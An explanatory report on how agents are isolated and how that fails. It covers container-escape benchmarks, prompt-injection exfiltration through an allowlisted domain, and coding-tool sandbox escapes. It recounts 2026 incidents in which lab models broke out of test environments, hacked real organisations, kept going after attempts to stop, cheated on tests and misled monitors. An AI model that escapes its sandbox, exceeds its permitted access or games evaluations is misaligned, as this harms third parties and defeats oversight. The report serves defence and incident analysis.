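When a company runs its agent in a container, how well the container separates the agent from the host machine depends on the container's privileges. An engineer weakens the separation by giving the container low-level control of the network or a direct connection to the host's own network, and removes it by giving the container access to the program that manages every container on the machine.

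Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, audited 12 open-source agents that test other systems for security flaws. They turned on each agent's strongest optional safeguards and assumed that an attacker controlled the system the agent was testing. The attacker could run code in all 12 agents' working environments and reach secrets, such as the model's access keys, in 11. The attacker could also get through to the host in some way with ten of the agents: all three that had no sandbox and seven of the nine that used containers.

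Eight of the nine had given a container privileges beyond the defaults, and three shared the host's network. Some network scanners need such low-level access to work, but the developers had often granted the privileges to the whole environment in which the agent ran its code. Pasquini and colleagues recommend putting the scanner in a separate container that accepts only a few specific requests. The agent's own container can then keep the default privileges, and it should hold no secrets.

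Seven of the agents also had rules against actions such as contacting government websites. None of these rules stopped an attacker who was already running code in the agent's environment, because the software checked only the actions the model proposed. The operating system or a network proxy outside the agent's control needs to enforce such rules.

Ten out of 12 would be a poor estimate for ordinary business agents, which seldom need such privileges or work on systems that an attacker controls. Pasquini and his colleagues also work for Cracken, which sells its own security-testing product. But any company could make the basic mistake of giving a whole container the privileges that one tool needs.

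### How well can models escape from containers?

A misconfigured container used to be fairly safe as long as nobody skilled was looking for a way out, but an agent can now look for one. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) measures how well LLMs can escape containers using SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 tasks built at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

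Each task places a model in a container with one deliberate, publicly known weakness. Four of the weaknesses concern the software that manages groups of containers, eight concern the container's settings or the program that runs it, and six concern the host's kernel. The model is told to escape but not which weakness is present. It succeeds if it reads a file outside the container. The container sits inside a virtual machine, so a model that escapes is still isolated from real systems.

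The researchers gave each model five attempts at each task, at first with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. They raised the limit to 100 million for models released soon after the benchmark.

| Model | Successful attempts | Token limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16% | 2.5 million |
| GPT-5.2 | 27% | 2.5 million |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 2.5 million |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 2.5 million |
| GPT-5.5 | 64% | 100 million |
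| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66% | 100 million |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 67% | 100 million |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84% | 100 million |

The last four percentages follow from the number of failures that Marchand and colleagues report, assuming 90 attempts per model. Some of the improvement may come from the higher token limit, but Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once. In all 14 of its failed attempts, the sandbox stopped responding, usually because the model had crashed it. The benchmark is now too easy to measure stronger models.

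With the lower limit, the best models reliably escaped through simple configuration mistakes that a security professional could exploit in under half an hour. They never solved the tasks in the two hardest categories. Many attempts cost about a dollar. The models also found four ways out that the researchers had not intended, two of which used default login credentials left in the virtual machine. People who build sandboxes for a living had overlooked these flaws, so a company's engineers could easily overlook similar ones.

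The benchmark shows that a company can't rely on an agent to overlook a mistake in its sandbox. It doesn't show that models can escape from a well-configured, fully patched container, because every task includes a known weakness and nobody monitors the model. The remedies are to remove unneeded privileges, install security updates promptly and put a virtual machine around the container. Marchand and colleagues cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which treats a virtual machine as the minimum and recommends a restricted container inside it.

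A virtual machine can also hide the agent from the company's security software. Claude Cowork runs its code in one, and corporate customers asked why their monitoring tools couldn't detect what happened inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards but accepts that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

### An open outbound network

A cloud environment that hosts ordinary applications safely isn't always safe for agents, though the many companies that already have one may assume it is. In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research tested two commercial agent systems and found this problem in both, even though the developers had followed formal coding standards and security reviews.

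One AI agent diagnosed and fixed bugs reported on GitHub. A stranger who could only file a bug report could plant instructions in the report. Once a developer asked the agent to look at it, the instructions could make the agent run commands on its host platform, despite restrictions on which commands it could use. The testers then connected from the agent's container to their own server, because nothing blocked outgoing traffic. The container could also reach cloud storage that held copies of other projects' code.

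The second system let customers build their own chat agents, which could include tools written in Python. Its container did not restrict outbound connections either. It also held security certificates and the addresses of internal services, which could help an attacker move further into the company's systems. Files stayed in storage between sessions, so one customer might have been able to read another's files.

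The developers of the GitHub agent relied on their existing infrastructure, including its monitoring, but the monitoring raised no alarm because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service rather than an outside address. The chat-agent platform had few restrictions because its developers expected customers to add safeguards before deploying an agent. Both teams left the network open because they thought someone or something else would protect it, though two systems are too few to estimate how often this happens.

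The fix is to block the container's outbound traffic except to an allowlist of destinations the agent needs. Eykholt and colleagues also advise removing secrets and unnecessary tools from the container before it runs. Deleting the container's storage after each session would prevent the leak between customers.

### When data leaves through a permitted domain

Even a short allowlist can permit more than a company expects. The virtual machine for Anthropic's Cowork blocked almost every outside domain, partly to stop prompt injections from stealing data (Willison, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, 14 January 2026). Two days after Cowork's preview release, the security firm PromptArmor showed that an attacker could still steal files from it.

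PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a demonstration in which a user gave Cowork access to a folder of confidential property documents and uploaded a document of the sort people share online. The uploaded document contained hidden instructions and an access key for an attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork followed the instructions and sent a loan estimate to that account without needing anyone's approval. The estimate contained financial figures and partial Social Security numbers.

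The proxy let the file through because the upload went to Anthropic's own service, which had to be on the allowlist for Cowork to work. The virtual machine worked as designed but didn't stop the data from leaving. PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but in a separate test the stronger Opus 4.5 also sent out customer records. The researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the same weakness in Anthropic's chat product. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged his report but not fixed the problem.

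A proxy that checks only the domain name can't detect what the agent is doing on a service or whose account it is using, so it treats an upload to an attacker's account the same as an upload to the company's. Every entry on the allowlist therefore permits every function the service offers, with any account the agent has a key for. This matters most for services that anyone can join, such as code-hosting sites and cloud storage. If a company allows a code-hosting site so that its agent can download software, the agent may also be able to publish the company's code there.

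Anthropic fixed Cowork by adding another proxy inside the virtual machine. The proxy checks each request to Anthropic's service and passes it on only if it carries the token issued to that virtual machine for that session, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. Anthropic couldn't make this check on its own servers, because a request from Cowork looks the same there as a request from any other customer's program.

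Other companies can apply the same principle by checking each request's account and action as well as its destination. The online shop's proxy could add the shop's own token to every request to the payment system, refuse requests that carry any other token, and permit only the function that drafts refunds. This takes more work than a list of domains, because the proxy has to read encrypted traffic and someone has to keep its rules up to date. The proxy also wouldn't stop an agent from posting data on a public page within the company's own account, unless the rules forbid posting.

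A custom proxy can also have flaws, as OpenAI found with its package proxy. Anthropic says that the established isolation software in its products has been dependable, and that the proxy it built itself failed in the Cowork case. A company with limited time for security reviews should probably spend it on the parts it wrote.

### Tools that run outside the sandbox

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only the agent's shell commands. If a company uses it to block a password file and limit the permitted domains, the agent's file-reading tool can still open the file and its web tool can still contact other domains, unless the company sets separate permission rules for those tools. A company that doesn't know this may believe the sandbox alone prevents both.

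Shell commands can run outside the sandbox too, because Claude Code may retry a command there after it fails inside. Depending on the settings, a person, a classifier, or nobody reviews the retry. An administrator can turn off these retries by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false. The agent's other tools still run outside the sandbox unless the company isolates the whole program.

Cowork runs local MCP servers, the ones installed on the user's own computer, outside its virtual machine. Anthropic at first ran them inside it, but they were hard to audit there, they broke when the virtual machine updated, and some needed databases on the host. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user might install. Administrators can decide which ones to allow, and they should probably review each as a program with access to the employee's computer.

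### Project settings that run too early

Coding agents often ask whether the user trusts a project before they start work on it, so a developer may reasonably believe that nothing in the project can run until they answer. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in Claude Code that broke this assumption. In one, mentioned earlier, a newly downloaded project's settings could make Claude Code run a command as it started up. Developers often open a stranger's project to find out whether it's safe, so the question came too late to protect them.

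Anthropic fixed this by having Claude Code wait to read a project's settings until the user agrees to trust the project. The company advises other developers to treat opening a project like a request from the internet. Claude Code also ignores some settings even in a trusted project. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project can't turn off permission checks or hand approval to an automatic reviewer.

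With a trust prompt, the user still has to accept a whole project at once, usually before reading much of it. *The one about AI guardrails, container escapes, and supply-chain trust* (Maher, 2026) describes research by the monitoring company Datadog on how settings in an already trusted project can influence OpenAI's Codex before the user types anything. It is safer to open unfamiliar code in a temporary virtual machine that holds no credentials.

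### Trusted software that acts on the agent's files

A coding agent usually has permission to write anywhere in the project folder. Damage can spread beyond the project because other programs on the developer's computer read those files. A code editor, for example, may look in the folder for instructions on how to build or test the software and then carry them out. If the editor runs outside the sandbox, the agent can write instructions that make the editor do things the sandbox stops the agent from doing directly.

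Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, describe seven sandbox failures in four coding tools: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Their employer, Pillar Security, presented the cases at the Black Hat security conference in August, according to SC Media. In four cases, the agent wrote something in the project that trusted software outside the sandbox later ran. In the fifth, the agent could reach a privileged background program that the sandbox did not restrict. In the sixth, the sandbox allowed everything its developers had not thought to block. The seventh was a flaw in a command-approval check. Li (2026), in *ParseGap*, counts 171 public advisories for this type of problem between July 2025 and October 2026.

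Cursor and OpenAI patched the flaws specific to their products. Google accepted the two Antigravity reports as valid but did not patch the flaws, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. Google lowered their severity because it considered them hard to exploit, since an attacker would have to persuade a developer to trust a malicious project. That is a real obstacle, but developers often download strangers' projects. Pillar has an interest in making the problem look serious because it sells software that monitors how other programs use an agent's files.

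A company can reduce this risk by running the editor, its extensions and the agent inside the same virtual machine, so that none of them has access to the host. It can also block the agent from accessing privileged background programs and require approval before the agent changes any file that can start another program. Before buying a coding agent, the company should ask the vendor which programs outside the sandbox read files the agent can write.

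The same weakness can affect agents that don't work with code. Suppose the shop's support agent can only draft refunds, but a program pays all outstanding drafts every night. Anyone who controls the agent can send money out. The damage an agent can do includes whatever other systems do automatically with its output.

### Why human approval wears out

Many companies rely on a person to approve whatever the sandbox doesn't prevent. The developers of the GitHub agent that IBM tested went further, telling Eykholt and colleagues that a user who asked the agent to look at a bug report was consenting to "any and all actions performed by the agent". But an attacker could hide instructions in the report that the agent would see and the user wouldn't, so the user couldn't meaningfully consent to them.

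People also stop reading the requests they can see. Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission prompts in the figures quoted earlier, and 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But they rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, so they do push back when a question seems worth their attention.

Users start a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions with permission checks turned off. Nearly half of active command-line users have written rules that approve some shell commands automatically, and most of those rules are broad enough to permit almost anything.

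Anthropic tested the attention of 1,053 paid professional testers by replacing the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Most testers missed the danger even at the start, so fatigue explains only part of the problem. They may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment and not on their own code. Still, a company would be unwise to assume that its staff catch most dangerous commands.

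One remedy is for agents to ask for permission less often. Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, and Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) attributes the drop to the sandbox's limits on both file and network access. A sandbox with only one of these limits would need more prompts or leave more risk.

#### The automatic approver

Anthropic's other remedy is auto mode, in which a classifier, rather than a person, reviews shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder before they happen. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the content the agent has read. This makes it harder for the agent to persuade the classifier to approve an action, or for a malicious web page to influence the classifier directly.

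The classifier works in two stages. A quick check, which leans towards blocking, flags 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower check then reconsiders everything flagged and cuts that share to 0.4%, but it also clears some actions that should be blocked, raising the share of overeager actions that get through from 6.6% to 17%.

The 0.4% comes from 10,000 actions by Anthropic's own staff, so it's fairly precise for that group. The 17% is less certain because it comes from only 52 real overeager actions, of which the classifier missed about nine. The true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In a separate test with 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the classifier missed 5.7%.

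If an agent took 10,000 actions that needed review and 20 were overeager, a classifier with Anthropic's error rates would stop about 17 of the 20. It would also block about 40 harmless actions. Most of its blocks would therefore be mistakes, but the agent usually only has to retry, because it receives the reason for each block and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts a person instead.

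In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history. The request does seem to permit some changes, but the classifier failed to check whether it permitted overwriting the history.

Auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't asked for. The second comparison is weaker evidence, because people may choose manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in longer uninterrupted sessions.

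Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every Claude Code plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*. A company that wants a different one has to set it centrally. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

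## How do AI labs contain their own agents, and where did that fail?

AI labs contain their own agents much as other companies do, with sandboxes, limits on outbound network traffic, separate credentials and monitoring. In 2026 these controls failed or were missing, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organisations' systems. Most of the break-ins happened during tests of the models' hacking skills. The labs had protected these tests less well than their ordinary work.

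The failures had different causes. OpenAI's agents exploited flaws in software that was supposed to keep them offline. In tests built by an outside firm, Irregular, nobody had cut the internet connection. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access on purpose.

### The labs' controls before July 2026

Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in early April. It expected well-resourced attackers to target its new Mythos models, and its own use of agents had outgrown its older controls. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. It also reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to customer data or to model weights, the files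 that make up a trained model.

Anthropic usually ran training and tests in sandboxes separate from its production systems, and it had its own models probe those sandboxes for weaknesses. Agents that employees used in their work were contained less completely. Anthropic mentions "sandboxing or auto-mode classifiers" only for the most autonomous uses, which implies that some of those agents had a classifier instead of a sandbox and that less autonomous ones may have had neither. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* also lists a case, disclosed by Anthropic in August, in which agents with access to sensitive resources were unmonitored and unrestricted.

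The April effort also missed tests of the models, especially those in other companies' environments. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live, but for most it only reviewed a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

OpenAI gave each training or test run its own container and controlled the network from outside the container. Agents often need to install software packages, but OpenAI didn't want the containers to contact public registries directly, so it hosted its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package service, and let the containers download from that. Some runs could also read web pages through a centrally controlled cache.

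OpenAI already used automated monitors to read the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents and of many models in training. But the monitors did not cover the tests that went wrong in July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Those tests also ran without the classifiers, system prompts and automatic action reviews that OpenAI's customers get, because OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities.

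### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The main test involved was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work offline, but they could reach the package service, which could reach the internet. A flaw in that service could therefore give the agents internet access. Many research runs also shared one credential for the service.

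According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents first used this route successfully on 26 May, during training. An internal team noticed disallowed internet access around the same time. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used the shared credential and a previously unknown flaw to become administrators of the package service. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced the activity to the test, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

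On 4 July the agents overloaded the package service and it failed. Responders then discovered the administrator access. They took the service offline, rebuilt it, blocked the flaw and removed the shared credential from new runs. The leaders handling the response did not understand the significance of what the agents had been doing since May, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The agents could still reach the internet through the rebuilt service. Early on 8 July, less than two days after it came online, they were on the internet again.

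On 9 July an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's direct block on outbound traffic stopped the attempt, but the agent then got out through the package service. Controls on outbound traffic are therefore only as strong as the services they let an agent use, including internal ones.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They started with access tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the public internet, then exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters. They copied production credentials, four private code repositories and some private data, including a 731 MB file from a user's account. On the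 way, they used an exposed account at an unnamed storage service and broke into a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July, eight days after the intrusion began, an alert about activity on OpenAI's own systems led the company to the agents.

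Even then, OpenAI responded more slowly than the agents acted. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI connected the two investigations on 20 July, told Hugging Face and publicly disclosed the incident the next day. It reports no effect on its customers' data.

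An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were looking for answers to the test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Many agents already had an answer that would have passed, but they kept going because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it.

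OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals. The flaws in the package service were new, so OpenAI could not have patched them in advance. But it could have removed the service's open route to the internet, given each run its own credential and stopped the test on 27 June. Any of these steps would probably have made the intrusion much harder, and stopping the test would have ended the run that set off the alert.

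### Tests that were never offline

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have had internet access. In six of them, Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Irregular had built the environments. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because the two companies had misunderstood each other. Claude could therefore reach the internet without breaking out of the environment, and it got into the organisations' systems with basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords.

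- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked the same company in four runs, because the fictional target shared its name with a real one. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In a later assessment, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published the malicious PyPI package described earlier and got into a security company's systems.
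- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day and contacted the three organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in.

The first search had missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abort it, but the abort command did not work. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the model tried to give up seven more times. Unable to stop, it gained administrator access to an outsider's machine and read one person's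 private information. A working abort command might well have prevented the intrusion.

Other labs had the same problem with Irregular's tests:

- **OpenAI** disclosed on 4 August that its models had broken into a real website with the same name as a fictional target. Hamit (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*, reports that the flaw they used was a basic one.
- **Meta** confirmed a day later that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had exploited a flaw in an outside service. Meta learned of this from Irregular, according to Griffin and Metz, in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*.
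- **Google** confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. It had guessed passwords in one case and found exposed credentials in the other two, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*. Google says that Gemini stopped each time it realised the company was real, and Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, reports that it retrieved no information.

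Anthropic's incidents occurred from January to July, so the internet connection may have been open for about six months without either company noticing. Each lab had hired the same specialist and relied on its environment being isolated from the internet. Trying to reach an outside website before each test would have exposed the mistake.

#### Did the models know?

In July, Anthropic said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure. Claude had been told it was offline, and its written reasoning described the real systems as simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this defence. It had accepted the models' stated beliefs too readily, and it now thinks the models tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real and pursued the task recklessly.

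The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic re-ran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but continued, stopping only when the signs were unambiguous. The internal research model's restraint also looks less reassuring than it did at first, because the model continued the attack in most re-runs.

Both explanations can be true. Anthropic still believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. But a better model would have stopped at the first good evidence that its target was real.

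### Internet access granted on purpose

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access when it tested seven models on simulated networks, so that they could download tools and the test would reflect what a human attacker could do. It had also turned off the developers' hacking classifiers. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

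In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, and no agent tried to break out of its sandbox. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected it on 28 July. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert, much faster than OpenAI had nine days earlier.

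AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. It also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Some task instructions were misconfigured, which made it appear to agents that they could not succeed without leaving the exercise. But agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too.

#### The wiki and the Australian health portal

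Two more OpenAI cases became public in September. In both, the agents seem to have been working for OpenAI rather than a customer, but the evidence is weaker than for the earlier cases.

The first incident involved DSEwiki, a small German wiki. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a group called Nightingale Collective found about 18,000 posts there from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The group linked them to a web research task, and Calcalist, citing Reuters, reports that the agents were cheating on tests. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and did not explain in its statement what it had known or when.

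The second was a break-in at the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. On 18 June, an agent researching public spending on medicines got past repeated access blocks, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to the AI Incident Database. The portal held health statistics rather than patients' records, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed any patient records.

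The Geek's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал сайт австралийского правительства*, a Russian-language report, says that the agent was running in OpenAI's internal tests and that OpenAI discovered the breach during a review in August. The report is a weak source for the important claim that this was an internal test, but OpenAI's own statement that its models "attempted to look up answers" is consistent with it. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia is also investigating why the government's own systems failed to detect the breach.

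Both tasks involved web research, so the agents were probably given some internet access on purpose. If so, these cases resemble AISI's more than the Hugging Face intrusion.

### Three causes, three remedies

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns that treating the incidents in the early disclosures as the same would lead to the wrong fixes. None of those incidents involved ordinary commercial use.

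| Cause | Incidents | Most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the boundary | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Remove indirect routes to the internet and add a second, independent barrier |
| A boundary that nobody switched on | Irregular's tests of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google models | Check that the environment is offline before every run |
| Access granted on purpose | AISI's test; probably the wiki and the Medicare portal | Permit only the necessary sites and actions, and monitor the agent as it works |

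Live monitoring could have limited the damage in all three cases, but only if someone had the authority to stop the agents and used it. Patching software would not have helped Anthropic, whose models used an open connection, and AISI would not have benefited from checking that the network was closed, because it had opened the network itself.

### What the organisations changed

#### Isolation

OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment where the incident began. It now requires high-risk or untrusted model code to run in virtual machines, with one layer of network controls at the sandbox and an independent layer around the wider cluster. It also bars agents doing high-risk work from reaching the internet directly or through another service, as the agents did in July. The only exception is a cached service that some tasks need. OpenAI is also building tools that use its own models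 to test these barriers continually.

Anthropic moved its high-risk internal hacking tests to stronger isolation. It searched the transcripts of recent internal tests and found no escapes from its sandboxes, but it did find misconfigurations that models had used. None led to a break-in elsewhere. Anthropic is also adding controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

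AISI is building finer network controls into its hacking tests, and its staff must now justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default.

#### Monitoring and the power to stop

OpenAI now requires monitoring of the model's written reasoning in all training and tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, if the alert on 27 June had counted as severe, the on-call staff would have been expected to pause the test unless they could establish in that time that the alert was false.

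OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may be optimistic, because OpenAI studied the incident and then improved its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour. A model's reasoning can also mislead monitors. Anthropic's monitors that read this reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the internet as simulated.

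Anthropic's new live classifier blocks attempts to escape and unexpected internet use before the action runs, then ends the task and alerts a person. In Anthropic's tests, its live monitors reliably detected the behaviour in these incidents, while the auto mode classifiers available to customers would have blocked two of the three main incidents.

#### Rules for outside testers

Anthropic paused hacking tests that outside testers ran on its unreleased models, then resumed them under new rules. The tester has to seal the sandbox except for a connection to the model, keep the access keys outside it, and verify all this before each test. The tested model should then try to escape, under close supervision and still offline, so that the tester finds any weakness first. Testers also have to check that each task can be solved, since models are more likely to exceed the test's limits when a task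 is unsolvable.

Anthropic wants test instructions to state limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", not as facts about the environment. An order still applies when the network is misconfigured. If a tester wrongly tells a model that it has no internet access, the model has a reason to treat everything it reaches as part of the exercise.

Irregular says it has fixed the known problems and is preparing a paper on safe testing. Google worked with it on changes to its procedures, and Meta has promised a full account of its own incident.

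#### Pauses in training

Both labs also slowed their research. Anthropic stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still off at the end of August. OpenAI shut down the research model behind the Hugging Face intrusion, paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the models it planned to release, and moved staff to security and safety work. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

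These pauses gave the labs time to work on the models as well as the barriers. OpenAI found that its research model had increasingly learned during training to probe its surroundings, because this sometimes earned a reward. OpenAI is now training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken. Anthropic had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month in April and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults, including tasks that rewarded cheating. It thinks the faults it missed may have contributed to its incidents.

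#### Outside checks

Most public information about these controls comes from the labs themselves. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two occasions when outsiders worked inside a lab. In March, one person from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They could not query the main model involved or directly examine the infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

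METR has since agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the incident period. The chief executives of both labs have promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's.

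## Are companies' setups weaker than the labs'?

Companies probably monitor their agents less closely than the AI labs do, and they have fewer people to respond when something goes wrong. There is too little evidence to tell whether their sandboxes and network controls are weaker too.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a commentary in SC Media argued that most companies are "far less prepared than OpenAI was". It gives no data, but it plausibly describes companies deploying agents with a prompt that tells the agent what to do, a service account, and some logging added as an afterthought.

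The answer depends partly on which of a lab's agents the comparison uses. Most of the labs' break-ins in 2026 happened during hacking tests, but an ordinary company's coding agent is more like the agents that lab employees use at work.

### What companies get by default

Customers who use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, start with much the same protection as OpenAI's own staff. According to Willison's *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025), the command-line version lets the agent write only in directories the user has approved and gives it no outgoing network access by default. Vaughan's *Running Codex Safely* (2026) reports that the local sandbox modes still had network access off by default in May 2026.

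OpenAI's employees have a looser network rule. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Web searches return pages from OpenAI's cache instead of live sites, which reduces the risk of prompt injection.

The main difference is enforcement. OpenAI's central settings permit only the modes that use a sandbox, so an employee can't choose to run Codex without one. Its security team also runs an AI agent that uses Codex's logs to triage possible security problems. A customer can apply the same settings, but its own staff have to write the rules and deal with any problems found in the logs.

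Companies can also use Codex in the cloud, where OpenAI runs it in isolated containers that can't reach the customer's own machines or unrelated data. Before the agent starts work, a setup phase can use the network to install the software the task needs. Claude Code, by contrast, starts on the user's machine with its sandbox off and relies on a classifier to review risky actions.

Other products vary even more. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven agents for *Harness Engineering*. Ten write code themselves, while OpenClaw passes coding tasks to other agents. The versions are from July 2026, except Claude Code's, which is from March.

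| Isolation | Agents |
|---|---|
| Own sandbox for macOS, Linux and Windows | Codex, Gemini CLI |
| Sandbox that the user has to turn on | Claude Code |
| Can run in a container or another separate environment | OpenHands, Mini-SWE-Agent, Hermes |
| No sandbox, but can work on a separate copy of the code | Mistral Vibe |
| None | Aider, Pi, OpenCode, OpenClaw |

By default, OpenCode lets the agent do almost anything inside the project folder. It asks the user when the agent tries to go outside the folder, tries to read a settings file that often holds passwords, or appears to be stuck in a loop. It has no list of forbidden commands, but Hermes has one that blocks twelve kinds of catastrophic command, such as wiping a disk, even if the user has turned off permission checks.

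Barbaste and colleagues conclude that leaving out a sandbox is a choice. Small teams with few resources don't explain every case, since OpenCode and Hermes are both large programs and also lack one. Pi's developers defend the choice in their documentation, arguing that a partial sandbox "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Pi's tools run with all the rights of the person who started Pi, so a company that wants isolation has to add its own.

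OpenCode has about 184,000 stars on GitHub, more than any other dedicated coding agent. Stars work like bookmarks and don't show how many companies use a product, but an employee who picks a popular open-source agent could easily end up with no isolation. Built-in sandboxes can also fail. Researchers escaped from those of both Codex and Gemini CLI in 2026, and the source-code study didn't test whether the sandboxes work.

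### Three designs from one lab

A company's protection can vary greatly between products from the same vendor. Anthropic, for example, isolates claude.ai, Claude Code and Claude Cowork differently, partly because their users differ in how well they can judge what an agent is about to do.

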